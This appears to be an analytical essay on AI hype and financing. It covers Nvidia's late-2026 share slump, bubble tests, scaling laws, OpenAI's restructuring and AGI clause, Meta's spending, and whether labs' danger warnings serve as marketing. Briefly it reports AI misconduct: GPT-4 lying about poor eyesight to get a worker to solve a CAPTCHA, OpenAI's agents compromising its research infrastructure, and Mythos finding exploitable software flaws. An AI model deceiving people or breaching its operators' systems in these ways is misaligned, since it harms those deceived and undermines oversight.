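Flight makes a strong case against the crash, but investors could have had good reasons to sell shares in companies such as DoorDash on Monday even if the memo was wrong about the economy as a whole. Mastercard, for example, could lose fees to shopping agents in a booming economy. Krugman thought some businesses could be disrupted rapidly, and DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang responded to the memo by saying that the ground was "shifting underneath our feet".

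### Nvidia in November 2026

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for weeks. On 8 November its board said it was investigating reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, and on 12 November the company announced that Huang had resigned. ABC News' *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns* (2026) reported that the shares opened more than 13% lower but were down about 5% later that morning, so an event study of the first minutes would find an effect more than twice as large as one that ran until then. Almazora's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns as shares tumble on succession fears* (2026) reported that the research firm Bernstein halved its price target.

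Nvidia's shares fell 12.75% over the five trading days to 13 November, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq rose (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise*, 2026). The wider market's movement therefore explains none of the fall. But the investigation and the resignation both fell within those five days, so the five-day figure can't separate their effects.

On 17 November Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, but its shares kept falling. By 20 November they had lost more than 29%, or about $1.4 trillion in market value, since the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Selloff Deepens as CEO Exit Raises Questions Over AI Spending* (2026). Investors wondered whether customers could keep spending hundreds of billions on data centres, and whether Nvidia could keep its partnerships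 without Huang.

The board reinstated him on 23 November, apparently at President Trump's request (Huamani and Madhani, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, 2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reports that Nvidia rose 31.48% that day and fell 5.86% the next. A rise that large would suggest that much of the earlier loss was about Huang, but it is hard to reconcile with the monthly total. After a loss of 29%, those two moves would leave the shares only about 12% down, yet 东方财富网's *美股三大指数集体收涨 英伟达11月累跌超25%、苹果月线五连涨* (2026) gives a loss of more than 25% for November, Nvidia's worst month since April 2022. Either the shares fell by about another 15% in the last days of the month or one of the figures is wrong. Other AI shares also surged on 23 November, so even if the reported rise is correct, it would not measure Huang's value alone.

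The S&P 500 fell about 3% in November, and an index of chipmakers fell 11.7%. Of Nvidia's loss of 25 percentage points, roughly 3 match the fall in the whole market, another 9 match the further fall in chip stocks, and 13 are specific to Nvidia. This split probably understates Nvidia's own part, because Nvidia is a large member of both indexes and its fall pulled them down. Its troubles may also have hurt customers that it helps to finance. But the rival chipmaker Broadcom was up 6% for the month on 20 November, so investors were not simply selling everything connected with AI chips.

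The Associated Press' *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) lists the broader worries behind the month's swings. Investors doubted that AI would earn enough to repay what companies were spending on it. High interest rates made borrowing for data centres more expensive, and the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections made stricter rules more likely. California's attorney general was investigating whether Nvidia's chips or secrets had reached China.

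None of this was a reaction to a new forecast about AI, although Huang had been one of AI's most prominent promoters. Past cases are also little guide to how his absence would have affected Nvidia's share price in the long run. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Fell Before Huang’s Exit as Board Names Kress Interim CEO* (2026) cites a study by the financial firm StoneX of 12 companies whose chief executives left over personal conduct. In the following year, seven of the companies' shares did worse than the S&P 500 and five did better. If each share had an even chance of beating the index, at least seven of the 12 would do worse 39% of the time.

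### Tests for an AI bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits cannot justify. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, Wang and Chen (2026) write the price as P = F + B, where F is the value of those profits, discounted for time and risk, and B is the bubble. People may knowingly pay for B if they expect to resell at a higher price. Suppose they want an average return of 8% a year and think there is a 20% chance each year that the bubble will burst and leave nothing. While it lasts, the bubble must then grow by a factor of 1.08 ÷ 0.8 = 1.35, or 35% a year, to give them that return. Researchers therefore look for prices that rise at an accelerating pace.

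The standard tests fit a simple equation to a share's price:

price today = constant + δ × price yesterday + recent changes + chance

If δ is 1, the price moves up and down with no tendency to accelerate, but if δ is above 1, each rise makes the next one larger. At a δ of 1.01, a price's distance above its starting level would double in about 70 trading days. Researchers estimate δ over longer and longer periods, and date the start of a bubble to the day when the evidence that δ is above 1 passes a set threshold.

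A very volatile share can pass the threshold for a bubble by chance. *Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) therefore allows for volatility that changes over time and uses different thresholds for a bubble's start and end. Its test dates the Nasdaq's dot-com bubble from April 1995 to September 2000. It finds explosive periods for Tesla from June 2020 to March 2021 and for Nvidia from January to August 2024, and more recent strong ones for Alphabet and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Older tests flagged many more companies.

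The Nvidia result shows that a "bubble" identified by this test may not mean the shares were overpriced. In November 2024, three months after the supposed collapse, they cost $147, more than at any time during the supposed bubble. The test uses only prices, and Nvidia's profits were also growing explosively, so the shares' fundamental value may have risen as fast as their price. Tesla's explosive period is more interesting because it includes the months when the company's value passed $500 billion, although it had no robotaxis. But the test cannot show whether investors were paying for robotaxis, cars or the hope of selling the shares to someone else.

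Wang and Chen would measure the gap directly by comparing a share's price with an estimate of its fundamental value, F. The result depends on the growth they assume, since a low estimate makes any AI company look like a bubble and a high one makes the bubble disappear. They conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places, such as highly valued private labs, speculative data centres and AI applications that earn little. In their view, the largest chip suppliers have profits that support much of their share price. They wrote in May 2026, before the autumn falls, and their conclusion rests on judgement as much as on the tests they review.

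Chelikavada and Bennett looked for signs of an AI bubble by training programs on patterns in scientific citations and share prices from 1994 to 2001, then applying them to 2017 to 2024. The dot-com patterns did not carry over, which could mean that there was no AI bubble or that it was a new kind. The training data covered only one earlier crash, so the test could hardly have shown which explanation was right.

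Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues showing that a steep rise in an industry's shares makes a crash more likely but does not reliably lead to low average returns. Technology leaders often discuss an AI bubble. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in September 2025 on railways and fibre-optic cable. He said both turned out to be very valuable even though many of the companies that borrowed to build them went out of business, which suggests that investors can be right about a technology and still lose money.

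### Why days are easier than years

Event studies measure price changes over days because that leaves little time for other events to move the price. Chance movements grow with the square root of time, so a given effect is harder to detect over longer periods. The table shows how visible a 10% effect of talk would be for a share that typically varies by 2% a day.

| Period | Typical chance movement | 10% effect, as a multiple of it |
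|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2% | 5 |
| 10 trading days | 6% | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 32% | 0.3 |
| 3 years | 55% | 0.2 |

An effect on share prices that is clear on one day can't be detected after a year. Studying more companies helps little because AI shares tend to rise and fall together. Researchers also have no market without AI talk for comparison. The 2.9% estimate for the dot-com years came from comparing internet companies with others, but by 2026 most large companies of every kind were talking about AI.

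Share price movements do not always last. In a 2007 study, Paul Tetlock measured the pessimism of a daily Wall Street Journal column on the stock market. Unusually gloomy columns predicted lower share prices the next day, by somewhat less than 0.1% for a typical increase in gloom, and most of the fall reversed within the week. This is consistent with the column changing investors' mood without telling them anything new. By contrast, companies that adopted dot-com names saw large gains that did not quickly fade, but these were small companies in an extraordinary year.

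A brief rise in a company's share price can have lasting consequences if the company sells new shares during it. Tesla priced its new shares ten days after Musk promised investors a million robotaxis. Even if his promise raised the price for only two weeks, Tesla kept the extra money from the sale.

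## How has the need for capital shaped what the labs promise and do?

Unlike Tesla, OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during their fastest growth, so they raised money in private rounds, in which a few large investors study a company's plans and agree on a price. Goertzel could tell Webmind's backers only that his thinking machine was nearly finished, but from 2020 labs could show investors a graph of how language models improved with more computing power.

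### Scaling laws

A language model learns by guessing the next piece of a text many billions of times. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss, which falls as the model gives a higher probability to the piece that actually comes next. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and nine colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they used larger networks, more text and more computing. If C is the amount of computing used in training, the relation was roughly

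loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing multiplies a model's loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, reducing it by about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 gives the correct next piece of text a typical probability of about 13.5%. Ten times the computing would lower the loss to 1.78 and raise that probability to about 17%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing.

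Although each equal step costs ten times as much as the one before, small falls in the loss brought abilities that anyone could notice. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate, answer questions and write simple programs without being trained specifically for those tasks. Labs could also test the curve before paying for the next step, using smaller trials than most other research projects can offer investors. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. If the full training run cost $100 million, those smaller runs would have cost about $10,000 each or less.

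The curve predicts a model's loss, but investors want to know about abilities and revenue. OpenAI's researchers admitted that some of GPT-4's abilities remained hard to predict. The details of the law also changed in 2022, when DeepMind found that labs had been building networks too large for the amount of text they used. With the same computing power, a network a quarter of the size did better when it trained on more than four times as much text. In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told a research conference that this kind of training would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. By then labs had also begun using computing power to let models practise on problems with checkable answers and think for longer before replying. OpenAI published similar smooth curves for that method.

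Like Moore's law, a scaling law is partly an expectation in the sociologists' sense, because nobody learns whether the curve continues unless someone pays for the next tenfold increase in computing power. It also gives investors reason to worry that a better model may not earn a profit, since rivals can buy the same computers.

### Anthropic's 2023 pitch

Anthropic offered an answer to that worry in 2023. Former OpenAI staff, including four of the ten people who wrote the scaling paper, had founded the company two years earlier. TechCrunch saw Anthropic's presentation for its third large funding round. According to Fast Company Middle East, Anthropic planned to sell to a dozen industries and wanted to raise up to $5 billion over two years to compete with OpenAI. The upper figure was more than the $4.6 billion at which the data company PitchBook had valued all of Anthropic that March.

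In the presentation, Anthropic also told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This could happen if a lab's models helped its researchers design the next ones, because the leader would then speed up with each generation. That made waiting risky for investors. Belsunces Gonçalves describes hype as creating the illusion of a window of opportunity that is about to close, which makes people afraid of missing out. The pitch fits this description, but that doesn't show the window was an illusion. The founders had better evidence than most people about how fast models would improve, and they may have believed what they told investors.

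By late 2026, no lab had a lead that others could not close. Anthropic came from behind during the years it had named, and by May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) was describing OpenAI as "playing catch-up". The claim was about what would happen after the 2025 and 2026 models, so it could still come true.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

When OpenAI's founders announced the non-profit in December 2015, they said its research would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Emails that OpenAI later published show that by 2017 they had concluded they would need billions of dollars a year for computing. They discussed creating a for-profit company with Musk but could not agree on who would control it, and he left the board in early 2018.

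In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Contrary Research links the change to the need to offer investors a return. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later. At the time, OpenAI said that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", so it would license its technology instead. Willison reprints the passage in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026).

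Microsoft built OpenAI a computer with 10,000 graphics chips, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster. This is the best documented link in the loop from forecast to money to result, because the money paid for the machines that produced the model. But larger models cost more to train and run, and licensing did not cover the cost. OpenAI ended up with ChatGPT, the product it had wanted to avoid. In 2024 Altman called advertising a "last resort", and in early 2026 OpenAI began showing ads to some ChatGPT users.

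The capped-profit design was tested on 17 November 2023, when the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. As the founders had intended, the directors had no duty to make money for investors. But nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and many of them were waiting to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The board had legal control, but the company could not operate without its staff and computers, and it needed investors' money for both.

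Investors then wrote conditions into their contracts. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion round in March 2025, could reduce its contribution if the restructuring did not happen by the end of that year. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to convert fully into a for-profit company after pressure from regulators and critics, according to Creative Collaboration's *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (2025).

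OpenAI completed a compromise on 28 October 2025. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Investors swapped their capped claims for ordinary shares. OpenAI (2025) valued Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, which implies a value of $500 billion for the whole company. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. That was about 19 years of OpenAI's revenue at the reported $13 billion a year, so the commitment made sense only if revenue grew enormously.

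### The AGI clause

Under the 2019 partnership, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The clause let OpenAI take Microsoft's money while reserving AGI, the most valuable thing it hoped to make, for its mission. It also gave OpenAI a threat to use in later negotiations, since its board could vote to end the licence. Microsoft got access to everything that came before AGI, and presumably thought AGI was too distant to worry about. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI builds a benign superintelligence, pays its investors their capped return and says goodbye.

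The charter's definition is hard to use in a contract because it leaves unclear how to measure economically valuable work and whether a system must do that work or only be able to. In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The documents Kahn obtained allowed Microsoft alone a profit of $92 billion, so under this test OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights only once it could pay Microsoft what it had promised.

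This was an odd measure of intelligence, because a chatbot that sold enough advertising might pass while a machine that cured diseases for free would fail. And because systems only had to be able to generate the profits, OpenAI could have tried to pass the test with a forecast.

By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's support to restructure, and Microsoft wanted rights that would continue after AGI was achieved. The table shows how the terms changed.

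| Agreement | Who decides that AGI has arrived | What Microsoft loses when it does |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, under a profit test of about $100 billion | Rights to AGI and later technology |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and access to confidential research methods, which would end in 2030 in any case |
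| April 2026 | Nobody, in the published terms | Nothing |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. The panel protected Microsoft from a premature declaration of AGI, and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* emphasised that the board could no longer declare it alone. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to be OpenAI's first choice of computing supplier. Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*, judged that Microsoft appeared to have won substantial concessions.

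In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for declaring it had not changed. Two months later they changed their deal again. By then Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which wanted to sell its models through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a fixed total. That share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel, and both Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

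Microsoft would not have negotiated in 2025 for rights to post-AGI technology if it had thought AGI was an empty term, useful only as a bargaining chip. It may have been protecting itself against AGI or only against an announcement of AGI, and the contract terms don't show which. Fixed dates and a capped total are also much easier for investors to value, which matters to a company preparing to go public.

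### The automated research intern

In a livestream on the day of the October 2025 agreement, Altman said it was "plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). In the same broadcast he put OpenAI's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion. The forecasts helped to explain this spending, because an AI that does research would need a great deal of computing and might be worth the money.

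On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defined the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition is easier to meet than the earlier one from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had described a system that could handle such tasks independently, according to a summary of Heaven's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

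According to OpenAI, by mid-August AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by one of its human researchers. Until June, the agents had done less work in total than the people. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would be more than $150,000 over a year of 250 working days. The agents' success rate rose between January and July on tasks of several lengths.

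Most of these numbers measure activity rather than discoveries, and OpenAI acknowledged that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Gear Live (2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. That complaint is fair about the word "intern" but less persuasive against the underlying trend, because researchers with limited time have little reason to hand agents more and harder work unless the agents help.

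The same publication includes unusual data on how a lab uses its computers when it slows down. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and computing for that kind of training fell sharply. On 7 August it restricted its newest model, Astra, because of early signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the next week Astra's share of the training computers fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved other models onto them, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Those percentages imply that total use fell by only around 2%. The July pause shows that OpenAI would give up some training for safety, but the August figures show how quickly its staff find other uses for computers the company is already paying for.

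Pachocki did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028, but thought they could transform research anyway. OpenAI still aims to build an automated researcher by March 2028 and reports "strong progress".

### Meta and superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg had the money that OpenAI lacked. In the second quarter of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $20.4 billion and had $47.1 billion in cash and securities. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so he did not need to win over other shareholders to spend on AI, but he wanted them to accept the cost. He also needed researchers. Meta's Llama 4 models had disappointed developers that April. In June Meta invested about $14 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive to lead a new laboratory.

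On Meta's earnings call of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg told analysts that superintelligence, which he defined as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, was "now in sight". In the transcript, *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he also reports "glimpses" of AI systems improving themselves, such as agents that had helped improve Facebook's algorithm, though in low volume so far. When Mark Shmulik, an analyst at Bernstein, asked how outsiders could judge his progress, Zuckerberg named the quality of his staff and models and the improvement of Meta's other AI systems, but gave no number or date. His finance chief, Susan Li, said generative AI would not bring in meaningful revenue in 2025 or 2026, but that AI for choosing advertisements already brought measurable returns.

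Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025) reported Meta's profits and Zuckerberg's prediction together. Profit per share had beaten analysts' forecasts by 21%, which is enough to explain the 10% rise. In October Zuckerberg was just as optimistic about superintelligence, but Meta forecast much higher spending and reported a large one-off tax charge, and its shares fell about 11% the next day. Investors seem to have cared more about costs and profits than about his optimism.

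On the October call, Zuckerberg explained why Meta was building early. If superintelligence came in a few years, Meta would be ready. If it took five or seven years or longer, Meta would use the spare computers for its advertising business, and at worst it would slow its building for a while (Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025)). Building too much could cost more than this argument implies, because computers wear out and go out of date. Meta spreads the cost of its servers over about five and a half years, so servers it bought in 2026 would be written off before superintelligence arrived on a seven-year timeline. Meta could recover their cost only through advertising and other products.

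Meta planned capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, roughly double its 2025 total. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 28% and its costs rose 55% (Meta, 2026). Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that capital spending in the following quarter was $34.9 billion, or 54% of revenue, up from 38% a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after such spending, was minus $2.1 billion. Meta had just launched Muse Wonder, its first frontier model, some 15 months after the "in sight" call.

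Meta also planned to move money to AI from its virtual reality division, which had been central to Zuckerberg's previous grand forecast, the metaverse. It planned a new class of non-voting shares to raise cash while protecting his control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Meta had plenty of its own money when it began its superintelligence plan, but it was now looking for outside capital.

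### Did the money or the belief come first?

On one reading, labs shape their forecasts to raise money and then have to live up to them. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's history, because its structure and its contract with Microsoft changed in ways the technology didn't require. The non-profit needed billions, and its investors demanded a different structure. The contract defined AGI first in terms of human work, then in terms of profit, and later dropped the definition.

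But the forecasts have failed less often than they should have if they were mainly sales talk. The scaling curves kept their shape over enormous increases in computing, and OpenAI's agents take on longer research tasks than they did a year ago. Late in 2025 Anthropic was earning revenue at a yearly rate of nearly $10 billion and had told investors that this could reach $70 billion by 2028, Fortune (2025) reported. Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that the rate was $80 billion by the end of October 2026. A yearly rate based on a good month can overstate revenue, but the $16.96 billion that Anthropic reported for the third quarter comes to $68 billion over a year. A company that exaggerated to raise money would be unlikely to beat its own forecast by almost two years.

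On the other reading, the labs say what they believe and investors pay for results. This fits Anthropic in 2025, which raised $13 billion after its annualized revenue grew from about $1 billion to over $5 billion in eight months (Anthropic (2025)). It also fits the computing deals of 2026, which Anthropic attributes to customer demand. It fits much less well with Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI, which had no product then, or with Meta, which spent tens of billions of dollars before it had a frontier model. Anthropic's investors also paid for more than results, since the 2025 round valued the company at $183 billion, about 37 times its annualized revenue. Sacra's figures put the multiple at about 19 in late 2026. OpenAI also loosened its definition of an intern in time for the deadline, which is hard to explain if the labs say what they believe.

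The two readings are easier to reconcile if investors choose among sincere people. Suppose twenty founders sincerely expect AGI in anything from five to fifty years, and investors fund the five with the shortest forecasts because those promise the quickest return. The public then hears mostly from people who expect AGI soon, although none of them has lied. The money also buys computers, so the funded founders are the most likely to produce results. Private forecasts might show whether this is right, since sincere founders should tell their colleagues what they tell investors. The emails made public so far are a weak test because many of the most revealing were written to Musk, whose money OpenAI wanted.

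Other companies have now planned around the founders' forecasts. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Nvidia expected AI labs it supports financially to make up "roughly a quarter of our business" in the coming year. At Semafor's November conference, Altman said that many chipmakers were each assuming that OpenAI and Anthropic would buy most of their chips. He expected demand for computing to keep growing over the long term, but doubted that it would match supply over the shorter periods for which those companies were borrowing and building.

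## Are warnings of catastrophe a form of advertising?

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who were competing to build more powerful AI, signed a statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. ScheerPost's *The AI Mythos* (2026) points out that Ford's chief executive does not launch a pickup truck with speeches about how many more people it will kill. It argues that AI companies sell a story of overwhelming power because a product that makes life slightly easier would not justify a trillion-dollar valuation.

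A warning that a product is dangerous is also a claim that it is powerful. Investors who would discount a boast may believe the warning, because companies seldom speak badly of what they sell. If the danger is years away, nobody can check the claim. A company can also use the warning to argue that it deserves special trust. According to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, Altman said of Anthropic that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify leaving AI to a few self-declared trustworthy people, though he conceded that some of the safety concerns were real. Ingram's *Anthropic's new Mythos model* quotes David Sacks's earlier accusation that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that hurt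 start-ups.

One omission by OpenAI supports the charge. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's training and failures, OpenAI described how GPT-4 got a worker on an errands website to solve a "prove you are not a robot" puzzle by claiming to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) notes that OpenAI left out the prompts and help that people had given the model. The omission made GPT-4 look more dangerous and more capable, and well-known writers repeated the story.

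### Critics who repeat the seller's claims

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's extravagant claims and turns them into warnings of disaster. Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, summarises Vinsel's example of social media. Critics warned that targeted advertisements controlled users' minds, and the platforms were telling advertisers much the same thing, on doubtful evidence. Vinsel thought money played a part too, because funders pay academics to study the ethics of technologies that barely exist. In later work, summarised by the National Education Policy Center, he added that researchers choose subjects such as self-driving cars because the industry is excited about them, with little thought for how common the harms are.

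Vinsel was criticising critics, but others have used his idea to criticise the companies themselves. He was the guest on a Vice podcast episode titled *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. His argument works only where the company's claim is exaggerated. Someone who warned in 2021 that AI would soon write convincing essays and working software was repeating industry claims that turned out to be correct.

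*Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) examines why gloomy stories about AI spread so well. Audétat, a sociologist in Lausanne, argues that attention is scarce and that decades of promises to cure every disease had made optimistic predictions hard to believe. His main example is a 2013 Oxford study in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at risk of automation. Reporters turned this into "47% of all jobs will be automated by 2034". In 2014 the Pew Research Center published experts' predictions that new jobs would balance the losses, but hardly anyone noticed. Audétat cites a review of about 200 reports on the future of work from 2013 to 2018, two-thirds of them from the last two years of that period.

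This shows that a frightening number can spread widely, but not that it spread because it was frightening. Audétat notes that the Pew report had no striking figure. PwC's optimistic $15.7 trillion forecast also spread widely, so having a striking number may have mattered more than whether the forecast was frightening. He says that large technology companies produced most such forecasts, but his best example came from academics with no AI to sell. He also says that media interest in AI dropped after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, but Vicsek's count of coverage in three American newspapers rose until 2019.

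*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) examines the excitement around ChatGPT, using the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis found four recurring themes: chatbots know everything, they are uncanny, technology giants are in a battle, and AI will bring either apocalypse or salvation. In his account, the excitement peaked with two open letters in 2023, one calling for a six-month pause in training and the other warning of extinction. No company paused training. The president of the European Commission quoted the extinction letter in a speech, and Bareis argues that such fears crowded out questions about misinformation and about who owns the models and data.

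Bareis's material is good evidence that fear and promise appeared together and reached politicians. It is weak evidence about motives, because he defines hype from the start as exaggerated and implausible, and he includes professors such as Yoshua Bengio in the same network as chief executives. He also found that the New York Times used the language of battle more than the companies' leaders did. He acknowledges that he collected no investment figures, so he cannot show that the fear brought in money.

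### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a few words of text with several plausible paragraphs. It released a small version but withheld the full one, saying people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it was not sure the decision was right. Headlines were less tentative, and several described the model as too dangerous to release. On 11 March OpenAI announced its capped-profit company.

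Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of AI companies, points out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped to found Anthropic. He calls their method "scare, hype, release".

In August two Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full-sized GPT-2, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI released the full model that November, after two intermediate versions, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 did little known harm, and withholding it delayed access by only a few months. The worry about the technology in general was better founded. By 2023 students were handing in machine-written essays, fraudsters were sending more convincing emails, and OpenAI was selling access to far stronger models.

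The timing fits the charge of advertising. Such a restructuring takes months to prepare, so OpenAI's leaders almost certainly knew in February that they would soon be asking for money. But they earned nothing from GPT-2, and many AI researchers, the people OpenAI most wanted to hire, ridiculed the decision. When Microsoft invested that July, both companies talked about AGI and computing power rather than the danger of fake text.

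### Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) states that defenders needed a head start because Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of a video program's code that automated tests had hit five million times without detecting it. Anthropic promised to release similar models once it had safeguards that blocked their most dangerous uses.

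Fortune had found draft blog posts about the model in a publicly accessible data store weeks earlier, so Anthropic did not fully control the timing. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, reports that the company was then worth about $380 billion. An AI professor told Nolan that the project was good for the brand, since it "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world". Richard Whaling, a security researcher, shared Anthropic's worries but suspected that it also restricted the model because it lacked the chips to offer one so large to everyone. If he was right, Anthropic gave up little by restricting it.

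Altman compared the offer to building a bomb and then selling a bomb shelter for $100 million. In Anthropic's announcement, however, $100 million was the value of the free use it promised participants. Anthropic did plan to charge them later, at roughly five times the price of its previous best model.

Marcus notes that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the announcement. By the end of May it was $965 billion, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*. But sales had grown about as fast. Nolan reports annualised revenue of $30 billion in early April, after growth of 58% in March alone, which implies about $19 billion at the end of February. The earlier $380 billion valuation was therefore about 20 times revenue, as was the May valuation, when revenue was $47 billion. Investors paid about the same per dollar of sales before and after the warning, although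 the publicity may have brought in some of the sales.

The evidence on the danger is mixed but mostly supports Anthropic. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos found in the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an older Claude model had found in a comparable scan, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. Mozilla was a partner in the project, but it had little reason to invent flaws because it had to repair its own software.

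In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier accepted that the software flaws Mythos found were real. But he disputed that Mythos was better than other models at finding them, called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic would not release its data. He noted that almost none of the flaws had been repaired. That made the data look odd to him, but unrepaired flaws would also leave the software open to attack, which was Anthropic's reason for caution.

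In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Marcus wrote that freely available models could do a fair amount of what Mythos did "in a simplified preparation". The simplification matters a lot because recognising a flaw in a passage someone has picked out is far easier than finding it among millions of lines. The independent developer Simon Willison found the risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

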